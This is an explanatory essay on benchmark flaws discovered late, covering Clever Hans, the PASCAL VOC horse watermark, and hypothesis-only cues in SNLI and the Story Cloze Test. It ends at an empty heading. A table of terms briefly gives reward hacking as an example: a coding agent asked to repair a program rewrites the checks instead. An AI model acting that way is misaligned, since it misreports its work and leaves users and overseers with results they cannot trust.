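# Why flaws in celebrated benchmark winners are discovered late, and by whom

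## Benchmarks, winners and unintended cues

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. A system that comes top of a well-known benchmark attracts citations, money and imitators. Some winners scored well for reasons that had little to do with the skill being tested, and people who had not built them often discovered this months or years later. The problem is older than computers, and researchers still name it after Clever Hans, a horse that performed in Berlin in 1904.

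### How a benchmark works

A machine-learning system, or model, adjusts itself to fit examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. To build a benchmark for telling waterbirds from landbirds, for example, the organisers collect several thousand photographs, pay people to label them, and split them at random into two sets. Competitors may use the larger set, called the training set, and its labels however they like. They must not train on the smaller one, called the test set. Each finished model labels the test photographs, and a public table called a leaderboard ranks the models by the share they get right. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" on which the field depends.

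A large model can memorise every training photograph and its label without learning anything that carries over to new ones. This is called overfitting, and testing the model on photographs held out from training exposes it quickly. But a held-out test set can miss a flaw that runs through the whole dataset, because the training and test photographs came from the same source. Any oddity in the training photographs is also present in the test photographs, so a model that exploits it can still score well.

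Many newer benchmarks, especially for language models, have no training set. The organisers publish only questions or tasks, and developers train on whatever data they can gather.

Ranking first on a benchmark is valuable. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), benchmarks began as a tool for deciding which research to fund and became the field's main form of argument, with researchers justifying a new method largely by showing that it beats the best previous score. The same work counts the 2024 Nobel Prize for John Jumper and Demis Hassabis, who built the protein-structure system AlphaFold, as the first for benchmark-driven research. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) lists citation counts, attention and business opportunities among the rewards that influence researchers. Companies include benchmark tables in their launch announcements, where customers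 who cannot test a model themselves will read them. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of about 100 critical publications from 2014 to 2024, notes that benchmarks play a role in American AI policy and that reliance on them for assurances of safety is growing.

### The unintended cue and its neighbours

An unintended cue is a feature that predicts the right answer in the benchmark but is not the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey led from the Technical University of Darmstadt, defines the idea formally. The relevant features of an input are those that a system solving the task as intended would use. A correlation between the answer and any other feature is spurious. When a model bases its decisions on such a correlation, the survey calls the result a shortcut.

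Some of these correlations exist in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time near water. Others come from how people collected the data. For example, all the waterbird pictures may come from the only photographer who signs their work. Which features are relevant depends on the task. If the aim were to recognise habitats, the water would be relevant and the bird would be a distraction.

A model can win a benchmark by relying on an unintended cue. In a hypothetical test set, 95% of the waterbird pictures have water in the background and 95% of the landbird pictures have land. A model that uses only the background scores 95% and wins, while a model that uses bills and feet scores 90% and comes second. The leaderboard would not reveal that the winner relies on the background. On new pictures in which each kind of bird appears equally often over water and over land, the winner would drop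 to 50%, which is chance, while the runner-up should stay near 90%.

The Darmstadt survey gives several reasons why models take the shortcut even when the proper features are available. The training data consist of pictures and labels, which don't specify the features that define a waterbird. Training tends to favour the pattern that is easiest to learn, and the background may be a clearer signal than the bird. Very large models can also memorise the few exceptions, such as ducks on lawns, so they can fit the training data without learning to recognise ducks by their features.

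Other faults can also make a score misleading, and people often mix them up.

| Term | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended cue | A feature beside the point predicts the answer | A model sorts lung X-rays by the notes at the edge of the image |
| Leakage | Information about the correct answers reaches the system through the construction of the data or the test | Two scans of one patient land on opposite sides of the split |
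| Contamination | The training data contain benchmark questions or answers | A language model trains on a web page that reproduces the test and its key |
| Reward hacking | The system satisfies the scoring rule without doing the intended task | A coding agent, told to repair a program, rewrites the checks instead |
| Labelling error | The answer key is wrong | A photograph of a wolf carries the label "dog" |
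| Deliberate cheating | People arrange a high score on purpose | A team secretly trains on the test answers |

heise online's *Smart Hans effect* describes work by a team led from the Technical University of Berlin, in which models sorting X-rays of lungs with and without Covid-19 sometimes relied on notes in the margins.

The categories overlap. Contamination is one form of leakage, and a leak may work through a cue, such as the anatomy of a patient who also appeared in the training data. Labelling errors are somewhat different, because random mistakes in the answer key tend to lower every competitor's score and need not change who comes first. When annotators are unreliable, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the best policy for benchmarking is to collect only one noisy label per item. An unintended cue is worse for a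 ranking, because it raises the scores of only the systems that use it. Cheating is the only one of these problems that is deliberate, and that distinction misled the first people to investigate the horse.

### Clever Hans

Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, spent four years teaching a Russian trotting horse named Hans with wooden pins, a counting frame and a table of letters. By the summer of 1904, Hans was tapping out answers to questions with his right forefoot. He appeared to add fractions, list the factors of 28, spell, tell the time and identify the note that spoiled a chord. Von Osten charged no admission and let strangers question the horse while he was away. Pfungst (1911), in *Clever Hans*, dates the start of the horse's public career to a newspaper article of 7 July 1904. Postcards, liquor labels and music-hall songs followed, and several well-known zoologists said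 they were convinced.

On 3 September Carl Stumpf, who directed the Psychological Institute in Berlin, publicly called for an investigation. Thirteen men took part, including Stumpf, the circus manager Paul Busch, the director of the zoo, a veterinary scientist, a retired major-general and a retired major. When they met on 11 and 12 September, one man watched von Osten's head, another his eyes and others his hands, while Busch watched his whole body. None of them saw a signal. Their report of 12 September ruled out only tricks and unintentional signs "of the kind which are at present familiar". Stumpf later complained that many people had read it as proof that Hans could think.

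The commission had come close to the decisive experiment. In five trials, the explorer Schillings gave Hans a number while von Osten was indoors, then left. Von Osten came out and asked for a calculation with that number, and Hans nearly always just tapped the number back. The members thought a misunderstanding in Schillings's instructions might explain some of the errors. Their control was also flawed, because the men who stayed in the courtyard had presumably learned the number, and Hans could see them.

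Oskar Pfungst, a junior co-worker of Stumpf's with no advanced degree, conducted the experiments that settled the matter. They ran from 13 October to 29 November, about four sessions a week, mostly in a canvas tent in von Osten's courtyard. Pfungst first varied what the questioner knew. Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 trials when only he could see the numeral on the card, and in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it too. In another series, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered a second, so that neither man knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right, against 29 of 31 when the two men had told each other their numbers. In a calendar test he got 4 of 14 right, but Pfungst later learned that the groom had been standing by and knew those four dates.

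The next tests checked whether Hans needed to see the questioner. With large blinders on, he answered 2 of 35 questions correctly when he certainly could not see the questioner, and 89% of 56 when he could. An earlier attempt with smaller blinders had nearly led to the opposite conclusion. Hans kept straining to look round them, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether he had succeeded. He answered 72% of those doubtful trials correctly. Von Osten counted them as trials without sight, which would have put Hans's score without sight above 50%. Several earlier observers had made the same mistake.

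Once it was clear that Hans needed to see somebody, Pfungst watched von Osten and found the cue. After asking a question, von Osten bent slightly forward to follow the tapping. At the right count his head jerked up very slightly, and Hans stopped. Schillings and the other successful questioners made the same movement without knowing it. Pfungst did too, then learned to make it deliberately and could draw any answer from the horse without asking a question.

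In Pfungst's account, Hans acquired his skill much as a modern model is trained. The pins, balls and spoken words changed from lesson to lesson, and only the teacher's movement at the end stayed the same. Von Osten gave Hans a carrot whenever the horse stopped on that movement, believing that he was rewarding arithmetic.

Expertise in detecting fraud had been little help. In the same weeks, a mare named Rosa was performing on a Berlin vaudeville stage. Her exhibitor bent forward to stop her tapping, a deliberate signal that Stumpf, sitting to one side, noticed every time. He did not expect a horse to read movements too small for a circus manager to see. Von Osten's behaviour also made a swindle seem unlikely, since he reportedly refused a vaudeville offer of 30,000 to 60,000 marks a month.

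Stumpf published the result on 9 December 1904, 155 days after the article that had made Hans famous and 88 days after the commission's report. On 28 December a New Zealand newspaper still reported, in *The Thinking Horse*, that a commission of experts had found no trickery. Pfungst's full account followed in German in 1907. Von Osten had by then forbidden further tests and gone back to exhibiting the horse. Animal behaviour research was the first field to learn the lesson, yet Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, complained that too many of its papers were still passing peer review without proper controls for cues from the experimenter.

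### The tanks that nobody can trace

In the usual version of a favourite machine learning parable, the US Army wanted a neural network (a kind of model loosely inspired by the brain) to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network did perfectly, even on photographs it had never seen, but then failed on a fresh batch. Somebody finally noticed that the original tank pictures had all been taken on cloudy days and the empty ones on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks.

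The story of a neural network that seemed to recognize tanks but had learned some other difference between the photographs is an excellent illustration of an unintended cue, but it probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay on gwern.net, collects versions going back to the early 1990s and finds that they disagree on almost every detail, including the decade, the army, the number of photographs, whether the tanks were American, Soviet or plywood, and whether the giveaway was cloud, shadow or a difference in developing the film. None leads back to a documented study. In a separate search, *Detecting Tanks*, the blogger Jeff Kaufman found a promising set of tank images but ruled it out because Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus had already printed the story in 1992. They called it a "legend", a word Hubert Dreyfus left out when he retold the story in a book that year.

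The tank story most likely began with a suggestion by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In 2013 he recalled a talk in Los Angeles about half a century earlier, at which someone described training a network to detect tanks. Fredkin suggested that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He did not mention anyone checking this. The essay's best candidate for the research behind the talk is an Army project by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, whose published method included a step that removed overall brightness from the images. If that identification is right, Fredkin's suspicion was wrong, though reasonable.

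The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, nonetheless lists the story as Incident 29, with the essay that debunks it on file as a report. The story of a classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the picture has also been misreported. Its makers trained it badly on purpose, to see whether people would spot the fault, but a 2017 retelling presented it as an accident. Stories like these spread because they are neat and everybody agrees with the moral. A case deserves weight as evidence only if it comes with a named system, a named test and a demonstration that someone else could repeat.

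### Four dates

Documented cases can also be timed using four dates: the announcement of the result, the first recorded suspicion of the flaw, the first public demonstration of the flaw with evidence that others can examine, and the correction or abandonment of the result, if it ever comes. The discovery delay is the time from the announcement to the public demonstration.

For Hans, the first date is 7 July 1904. Accusations of fraud began almost at once, but they were mistaken. The correct suspicion, that the horse was reading signs people gave unknowingly, was in print by 22 September, when the *Frankfurter Zeitung* reported a conversation with Stumpf. The demonstration came on 9 December. Schillings accepted it and stopped believing the horse could think. Von Osten, the horse's owner, never accepted it, so there is no fourth date for him.

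The second date is usually the hardest to establish, because doubts are easy to voice and people tend to overstate their earlier ones in hindsight. After the December report, several people announced that they had been right all along, and Stumpf asked why they had waited so long if they had convincing proof. Fredkin's remark shows the opposite risk, since retelling turned a suspicion into an accepted fact. The tank story has no dated announcement and no demonstration, so its delay can't be measured.

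## A cue shared by training and test pictures: the PASCAL VOC horses

The case of the PASCAL VOC horses, unlike the tank story, has a named benchmark, software anyone can download and an experiment others can repeat. PASCAL VOC was an annual contest in recognising everyday objects in photographs, named after the European research network behind it. In the 2007 edition, about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a small copyright tag near the bottom edge. A leading type of classifier learned to treat the tag as a sign of a horse, and nobody reported this until 2016.

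### A carefully made benchmark

The organisers had tried hard to avoid bias. In *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge*, Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues describe a program that downloaded 500,000 photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr, using search words such as "gallop", "paddock" and "dressage" for horses. They expected these photographs to be "unbiased" because nobody had taken them with object recognition in mind. Software removed duplicates and near-duplicates. Annotators then met at the University of Leeds, went through 44,269 of the pictures and drew boxes around every object in 20 classes. An organiser checked each annotation. The resulting dataset had 9,963 pictures, 5,011 for training and 4,952 for testing, with horses in 287 of the training pictures and 274 of the test pictures.

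The contest rules were also strict. In 2007 entrants received the test pictures without labels and could submit only one set of results per method. In 2005 the organisers had released the test labels, and some teams had tried many settings on the test set and reported only the best result.

The organisers did discover one bias. The dataset had too many Christmas trees, because Flickr listed recent pictures first and the program ran in January. They added random dates to the next year's searches. But the searches did not consider who had published a picture, and the tagged horse pictures all came from a single horse-themed image site. People had looked at each of these pictures at least twice, but they were looking for horses, and the small print in the corner didn't affect where to draw the box.

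### Why the test pictures could not expose the tag

Suppose a classifier can find a share *r* of the horse pictures from the animal alone. This share is its recall. Suppose also that a tag appears in a share *q* of the horse pictures and in no others, and that the classifier answers "horse" whenever the tag is there. It then finds all the tagged pictures and a share *r* of the rest, so its recall is

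*q* + *r*(1 − *q*) = *r* + *q*(1 − *r*).

With *q* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.7, take 100 horse pictures. The classifier finds all 20 tagged ones and 56 of the other 80, which makes 76 instead of 70. (This assumes that the tagged horses are otherwise no easier or harder to recognise than the rest.)

The organisers had divided one pool of photographs in two, so *q* was about a fifth in both halves. In the example, the tag lifts recall from 0.70 to 0.76 on both the training and test pictures. Researchers look for overfitting by comparing training and test recall, which would match here. A larger test set from the same pool would only measure the 0.76 more precisely. Somebody would have to test the classifier on horse pictures from another source to see the 0.70.

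An advantage of six points would have been plenty to win the horse category in the 2007 contest, where the top three entries scored 77.5, 76.5 and 75.7. The comparison is rough because the six points are recall and the contest scores are average precision, which is higher when the classifier is more confident about pictures that contain horses than about the rest. But a tag that appears only on horse pictures helps on both measures and causes no false alarms.

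In their one test on pictures from elsewhere, the organisers ran nine methods trained on the 2007 pictures on the 2006 test set. All nine did worse there, by 5.0 to 12.7 points. Everingham and colleagues suggested that the classifiers might have fitted "peculiarities" of the 2007 data, and mentioned the time of year as a possible factor. The figures combined ten classes, so they gave no particular reason to look at horses.

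They also examined which pictures the classifiers ranked highest. The top false alarms for "bicycle" were birds sitting on branches, presumably because twigs resemble tubes and spokes. For "chair" they were rooms that could easily have contained a chair. This check on what the winners had learned correctly identified a heavy reliance on background, but false alarms can't reveal a cue that appears only on correct answers. The top-ranked horses might have revealed the tag, but the paper shows pictures for five other classes.

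### An old method that kept up on horses

A Fisher vector classifier describes a picture by the statistics of its small patches. It records the pattern of edges in each patch, compares the patches with 256 typical ones learned from the training pictures, and calculates how they differ on average. It does this for the whole picture, then separately for three strips and four quarters. A weighted sum of these numbers gives the score for each class. Because the bottom-left quarter has its own numbers, the classifier can easily learn a tag that keeps appearing there.

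An early version from Xerox's European research centre came third in most classes of the 2007 contest. An improved version published in 2010 made the approach one of the leading ways to classify images until neural networks overtook it.

In *Analyzing Classifiers* (2016), Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues compared the two approaches on the 2007 test. They used a public toolkit to train a Fisher vector classifier on the 2007 pictures. They also took a neural network already trained on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection, and adapted it to the PASCAL classes.

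| Class | Fisher vector classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Sheep | 49.58 | 74.04 |
| Boat | 70.88 | 77.20 |
| Horse | 80.45 | 81.60 |
| Average of all 20 classes | 59.99 | 72.12 |

The 2016 paper gives the Fisher average as 55.99. This looks like a misprint, since the paper's 20 class scores average 59.99, which is also the figure in the follow-up paper.

The older method scored 12 points lower than the network on average, but only about one point lower on horses. From the scores alone, it seemed to have learned to recognize horses about as well as the network had.

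### Passing the score backwards

The team used layer-wise relevance propagation to see what each classifier relied on. The method starts with the final score for a class such as "horse" and passes it back through the calculation, layer by layer, to the pixels. This produces an attribution map, a picture showing how much each part of an input contributed to a system's decision.

Suppose a tiny network's final score is 8, the sum of 6 from unit A and 2 from unit B in the layer below. A then receives 6 points of relevance and B receives 2. If A's value came from two pixels, with the first contributing 1 and the second 3, its 6 points are split in the same proportion, into 1.5 and 4.5. If B's value came equally from the second pixel and a third, each of those pixels receives 1 point. The three pixels end up with 1.5, 5.5 and 1, which again add up to 8.

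The general rule for the relevance *R* of a unit *i* is

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ) *R*ⱼ,

where *z*ᵢⱼ is the amount that unit *i* contributed to unit *j* in the layer above. The fractions for each upper unit add up to one, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, liken this conservation rule to Kirchhoff's laws, under which the current entering a junction in an electrical circuit must also leave it. Pixels that count against the class can receive negative relevance. Some versions of the rule add a small number to the denominator to avoid dividing by almost nothing, and then the total is only approximately conserved.

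For the Fisher vector classifier, the team traced the score back from the weighted sum to the numbers describing the picture, then to the patches. They spread each patch's share evenly over its pixels, so these maps are blurrier than the network's. As a check, they replaced parts of the pictures with noise, starting with the most relevant parts. The Fisher classifier's scores fell faster than when they replaced parts at random.

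### The bottom-left corner

On one horse picture, the network's map highlighted the horse, while the Fisher map put almost all the relevance in the bottom-left corner, where the team noticed a copyright tag. The same corner stood out when they averaged the maps of many horse pictures.

A follow-up paper, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), reports similar tags in about a fifth of the horse pictures, in the training and test halves alike. When the researchers erased the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's answer hardly changed. The Fisher classifier correctly found no horse in a picture they made of a sports car on a green meadow, but it reported one after they pasted in the tag. Pfungst had used much the same two tests to show that Hans was responding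 to the questioner's movements. He blocked the horse's view of the questioner, and then made the telltale movement on purpose.

Four-fifths of the horse pictures had no tag, so the tag doesn't explain most of the score of 80.45. Many of the untagged pictures showed riding competitions, and the classifier also used the hurdles. For boats it used the water, and it classified a photograph of a shipwreck on land as "aeroplane".

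An average can easily hide a cue that affects only a fifth of a class. The 2016 paper also measured the ratio of relevance per pixel outside the boxes around the objects to relevance per pixel inside them. For the Fisher classifier, this ratio was 1.08 for boats, a clear warning, but only 0.40 for horses, lower than for sofas or potted plants.

The researchers, most of them in Berlin, were extending their explanation method to a new type of classifier, not checking a rival's result, and the horses made a good demonstration. By their account the flaw had gone unnoticed for "almost a decade", counting from the release of the pictures rather than from the 2010 classifier, which matters when comparing discovery delays. A simpler check might have found it sooner. A classifier trained only on the bottom-left corners should have recognised a suspicious number of horses. The partial-input baselines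 that later exposed flaws in language tests use the same idea.

### A second cue, in the finders' own network

Someone still had to look at the right map and notice the corner. Anders and colleagues point out that such inspection depends on the examiner's keen eye and knowledge of the subject, and becomes hopeless with thousands or millions of maps. The 2019 paper therefore introduced spectral relevance analysis, a way to sort the maps.

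The procedure shrinks every map for a class to a grid of 20 by 20 and links each one to the maps most like it. It then looks for groups with many links inside them and few to the outside, and a person examines examples from each group. The Fisher maps for "horse" fell into four groups:

- the horse and its rider
- the tag on upright pictures
- the tag on wide pictures
- hurdles and other riding equipment

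Sorting the photographs themselves showed no such division, because a tag covers too few pixels to make two photographs look alike. The neural network's maps for horses did not split into groups either.

Its maps for aeroplanes did, because of how the team had prepared the pictures. The network accepted only square pictures, so the team had filled the empty strips by repeating the pixels at the edge of each photograph, which is common practice. Around an aeroplane in flight, this produces smooth bands of blue, which the network had learned to use as evidence of an aeroplane. The researchers had already inspected the maps for all 20 classes by hand and missed this.

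They tested the suspicion by filling the strips in other ways. On real aeroplane pictures, mirrored picture content, random colours and random noise all lowered the average score for "aeroplane", and noise lowered it most. On pictures without aeroplanes, plain sky-blue strips produced a higher score than noise did. The network still relied mainly on the aeroplanes, so this was a weaker fault than the Fisher classifier's. But the researchers had created this cue themselves, in the network they had used as the sound one in their comparison. They had prepared the training and test pictures in the same way, so the test score could not reveal the cue, just as it had not revealed the tag.

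### How the story changed in the retelling

The neural network did not use the watermark, and most of the horse photographs didn't have one. People often blame the wrong system, though. An anonymous set of online notes, *clever hans effect*, describes a network that relied on a watermark in the corner of every horse photograph.

The other common error appears in the researchers' own publicity. Fraunhofer HHI's *How intelligent is Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), a press release issued jointly with two universities, describes a system that had "won several international image classification competitions" some years before. The researchers had in fact trained the classifier in the experiments themselves, using the public toolkit. The most similar of the original 2007 entries was Xerox's, which scored 75.7 on horses and won only one of the 20 classes. It was trained on the same tagged pictures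 and may have used the tag too, but neither paper tested it. The evidence therefore counts against a type of system that did well on the benchmark, not any particular contest winner.

In the same release, Klaus-Robert Müller, one of the senior researchers, called it "quite conceivable" that up to half of the AI systems then in use relied on such strategies. That was a guess, and tests of two classifiers on one set of photographs can't support it.

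### Can the maps be trusted?

A recent experiment challenges the idea that the maps show what a classifier has learned. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) made three versions of a collection of 9,600 cat and dog pictures. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped to tell them apart. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it gave no help. The third had no watermarks. They trained neural networks on each version and computed maps with five attribution methods, two of them forms of layer-wise relevance propagation.

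The watermark stood out in the maps for every network. If the maps reflected what a network had learned, it should have stood out mainly for networks trained on pictures in which it was a useful cue. The watermarked area typically received about twice the average relevance, even for networks trained without watermarks. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that figure, depending on the method, while its usefulness as a cue in training explained 2% or 3%. A simple edge-detecting filter, which uses no information about any network, produced similar maps.

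Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly highlight whatever is conspicuous in a picture. Moreover, a well-trained network may need to detect a watermark to discount it, for example where it covers part of a dog. A map can't show whether the network is discounting the watermark or relying on it, and "correcting" a network that discounts it could make the network worse.

This is a serious objection to treating a map as proof. A copyright tag is a sharp, bright detail, so the Fisher maps might have highlighted it even if the classifier had not used it. The objection is less damaging to the PASCAL case as a whole, because the experiment used neural networks, not Fisher vector classifiers, and in the original comparison the network's map did not highlight the tag. That contrast is only suggestive, since the researchers used different versions of the propagation rule for the two systems.

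The edits are much better evidence because they don't depend on the maps being right. They test how the answer changes when the picture does. Erasing the tag made a horse unrecognisable to the classifier, and pasting it beside a car made the classifier report a horse. Neither should have happened if the classifier had merely registered the tag or discounted it. The new experiment supports this kind of test. Networks trained with the useful watermark scored 92 out of 100 on similar pictures, where guessing would score 50. Their score fell to 79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs, and to 86 when there was no watermark. Networks trained with the useless watermark scored about 89 on all three versions.

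Edits have a weakness too, since a few edited pictures might be unrepresentative. The 2019 paper partly addresses this by comparing all the tagged horses in the test set with all the untagged ones. The Fisher classifier found a considerably larger share of the tagged horses than of the untagged ones. The tagged pictures came from one site and might have been easier, but then the neural network should also have done better on them, and its results were largely the same with or without the tag.

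## Language tests that could be passed without the question

Language researchers can easily check for unintended cues by hiding a part of each question that should be needed to answer it, then seeing how well a simple model does on the rest. This is much like training a classifier on only the bottom-left corners of the PASCAL pictures. Between 2016 and 2019, this check exposed flaws in three well-known tests of language understanding. In two of the three cases, the people who exposed the flaw had just set a record on the test.

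### Hiding the indispensable part

In natural language inference, a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides how the second relates to the first. Tsuchiya (2018), in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, gives the hypothesis "Two children are swimming in the pool." It follows from "Two boys are swimming in the pool" (entailment), conflicts with "Two women are swimming in the pool" (contradiction), and may or may not be true if "Two girls are playing basketball" (neutral). Without a premise, a system should have no way to choose between the three labels.

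To build a partial-input baseline for such a test, a researcher

1. deletes the premise from every training and test item but keeps the label,
2. trains a simple classifier on the hypotheses,
3. scores it on the test hypotheses, and
4. compares the result with the score from always giving the most common label.

The last step matters because chance can be higher than one in three. In SICK, an inference dataset from 2014, 56.7% of the test items are neutral, so a classifier could get 56.7% without learning anything, by labeling every item neutral.

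A high score from a classifier that sees only one of the two sentences proves that the benchmark contains a cue. A winner that reads both sentences may not have used that cue, since it could reach the same answers properly. In the terms of *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, the cue is a spurious correlation, and the winner has to be tested separately to find out whether it uses the cue as a shortcut.

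A low score doesn't show that a benchmark is sound either. Tsuchiya's classifier answered "neutral" for nearly every SICK hypothesis and scored no better than always choosing the most common label. Yet Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, cite 2014 work showing that SICK's labels were highly predictable from features such as negation and the words the two sentences share. Tsuchiya's classifier couldn't count shared words because it saw only one of the two sentences.

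The classifier sometimes gets the right answer from knowledge about the world rather than from a quirk of the data. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) found that in one dataset it could distinguish experts, who are sentient, from a campaign, which is not. Such an item still doesn't test whether a system can draw a conclusion from a premise.

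### Sentence pairs written to order

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues released the Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) dataset in August 2015 with their paper *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. With 570,152 sentence pairs, it was about a hundred times larger than anything similar, and neural networks could compete on the task for the first time. About 2,500 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote the hypotheses. Each saw the caption of a photograph, but not the photograph, and wrote one caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the examples in the instructions were "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch".

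The writers fell into habits. For a true caption, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "animal" or "instrument", and dropped numbers and genders. For a caption that might be true, they added a purpose or a detail. The easiest way to write a false one was to say that nobody was there or everybody was asleep. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the example in the instructions encouraged some of these habits. Poliak and colleagues counted 52 uses of "Nobody", all in contradictions, and 108 of "sleeping", 88% of them in contradictions. Length was also a clue to the label, since the median neutral hypothesis had nine words while 60% of the entailed ones had seven or fewer.

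The words that best predict the answer are fairly rare, so a classifier has to combine many clues, but simple classifiers can do that. Three groups published the result in the spring of 2018.

| Study | Classifier | Score on SNLI from the hypothesis alone | Score from the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsuchiya | Naive Bayes, using word counts | 63.3% | 34.3% |
| Gururangan and colleagues | fastText, using words and word pairs | 67.0% | 34.3% |
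| Poliak and colleagues | Neural network | 69.0% | 34.3% |

A score of 67% doesn't mean that the clues give away 67% of the answers, because guessing would get a third of them right anyway. Suppose the clues settle a share *c* of the items and the classifier guesses on the rest. Its score is then *c* + (1 − *c*)/3, which equals 0.67 when *c* is about one half. (Real clues only make a label more or less likely, so this is a rough figure.)

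SNLI's makers asked four more people to label each of about 57,000 pairs, and in 98% of cases at least three of the five labels agreed, which showed that the labels were mostly sound. But the checkers saw both sentences, so they had no reason to notice that the hypothesis alone was often enough to predict the label. The first example in the 2015 paper's table of randomly chosen pairs describes a man inspecting a uniform, with the false hypothesis "The man is sleeping". One of the paper's own classifiers used the words of the hypothesis as one of its six types of feature, and scoring that feature by itself would have revealed the problem.

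Poliak and colleagues ran the check on ten inference datasets, and on six their classifier did better than always guessing the most common label. The relative gains were largest on SNLI and its more varied successor MultiNLI, the two whose hypotheses people had been asked to write. On a third dataset, which its makers had generated from templates, the classifier scored 86.6% without the premise, while the best published system scored 80.6% with it. On the remaining four, including SICK, it did no better than guessing the most common label. SICK's sentences come from much the same photo captions as SNLI's, but its makers altered them using fixed rules, and Tsuchiya suspects that this difference explains why SNLI had the cue and SICK did not.

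### Did the leading systems use the clues?

Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into "easy" items, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. They then retrained three high-performing systems that read both sentences. The systems scored 84.7%, 85.8% and 86.5% on the full test, but only 69.4%, 71.3% and 72.7% on the hard items. The team concluded that they relied heavily on the clues.

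The split doesn't quite prove that, because items that mislead a simple classifier may be harder for other reasons too. The hypothesis-only classifier gets every hard item wrong by definition, so a system that gets 73% of them right has probably learned a good deal from the premises. Although the three systems' scores were inflated, they finished in the same order on the hard items as on the full test, both on SNLI and on the two test sets of MultiNLI.

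Tsuchiya tested the systems more directly by training two neural networks on complete SNLI pairs, then replacing every word of the test premises with a symbol for "unknown word". A network that relied on the premise should have dropped to about chance. One fell from 76.8% to 54.1% and the other from 81.4% to 48.6%, both still well above the 34.3% they would have scored by always choosing the most common label. Nobody had trained these networks to answer without a premise, so they must have picked up the clues during ordinary training. The network with the better original score lost more, which suggests it had used the premise more.

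Hiding one sentence can't reveal a cue that depends on both. In 2019 Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen looked for such a cue with a test set called HANS. They suspected that systems answered "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appeared in the premise, so they wrote pairs for which this rule fails, like "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge". Systems trained on MultiNLI, including Google's language model BERT, wrongly accepted most of these hypotheses. Like pasting the tag beside the sports car, this tested the systems' behavior and not just the data.

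### A winning team that reported the flaw

The Story Cloze Test, published in 2016, gives a system the first four sentences of a short story and two possible endings. In one item, Kathy finds a great pair of shoes for $300 and buys them. The right ending is "She felt buyer's remorse after the purchase", and the wrong one is "Kathy hated buying shoes".

Its makers had tried to keep out unintended cues. The same person wrote both endings of a story, so differences between writers could not reveal the answer. Other people confirmed that the right ending made sense and the wrong one did not. Nine baseline methods scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. The official training stories had only right endings, so a system could not learn from them what wrong endings look like. But the makers also released a development set of 1,871 stories with both endings, and contestants could train on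 it.

Eight teams entered a contest on this test in early 2017, when the best previous score from the test's makers was 58.5%. A team from the University of Washington won with 75.2%. In their description of the system, Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *Story Cloze Task*, explained that it combined two kinds of evidence. A language model trained on the stories estimated how much more likely each ending became once the story was known:

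*P*(ending | story) / *P*(ending).

Choosing the ending with the higher ratio scored 67.7%. The other evidence was style, measured by the length of an ending, short runs of letters, and patterns of common words and parts of speech. A classifier that used only the style of the endings, and none of the stories, scored 72.4%, which would have beaten five of the other seven teams.

The team had gone looking for this difference, on the theory that people write differently when they have to produce something wrong. A longer paper, *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style* (Schwartz, Sap and colleagues, 2017), came out in February 2017, two months before the contest workshop. It reported that wrong endings were slightly shorter, had fewer pronouns and used more negative words such as "hates", while right endings had more exclamation marks. Another group independently found much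 the same thing and reached 72.5% from the endings alone.

The contest's organisers, Mostafazadeh, Roth and colleagues (2017), were impressed by the style classifier, but in *LSDSem 2017 Shared Task* they left open whether it had found a flaw in the test or something general about how stories end. A year later, Sharma, Allen and colleagues (2018), a team that included the test's lead author, treated the finding as a flaw in the test and tried to repair it. In *Tackling the Story Ending Biases in The Story Cloze Test*, they asked writers to alter the real ending of a story until it no longer made sense, while keeping its length within three words of the original. On the new version, the leading system fell from 77.6% to 60.8%. A classifier that saw only the endings fell from 71.5% to 64.4%, which was higher than the leading system's score and still well above chance. People scored 100% on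 both versions.

The paper directed readers to the contest's web page for the repaired version, but in August 2018 a forum user could find no mention of it there (rspeer, 2018, *Where is Story Cloze Test 1.5?*).

### A score too good to believe

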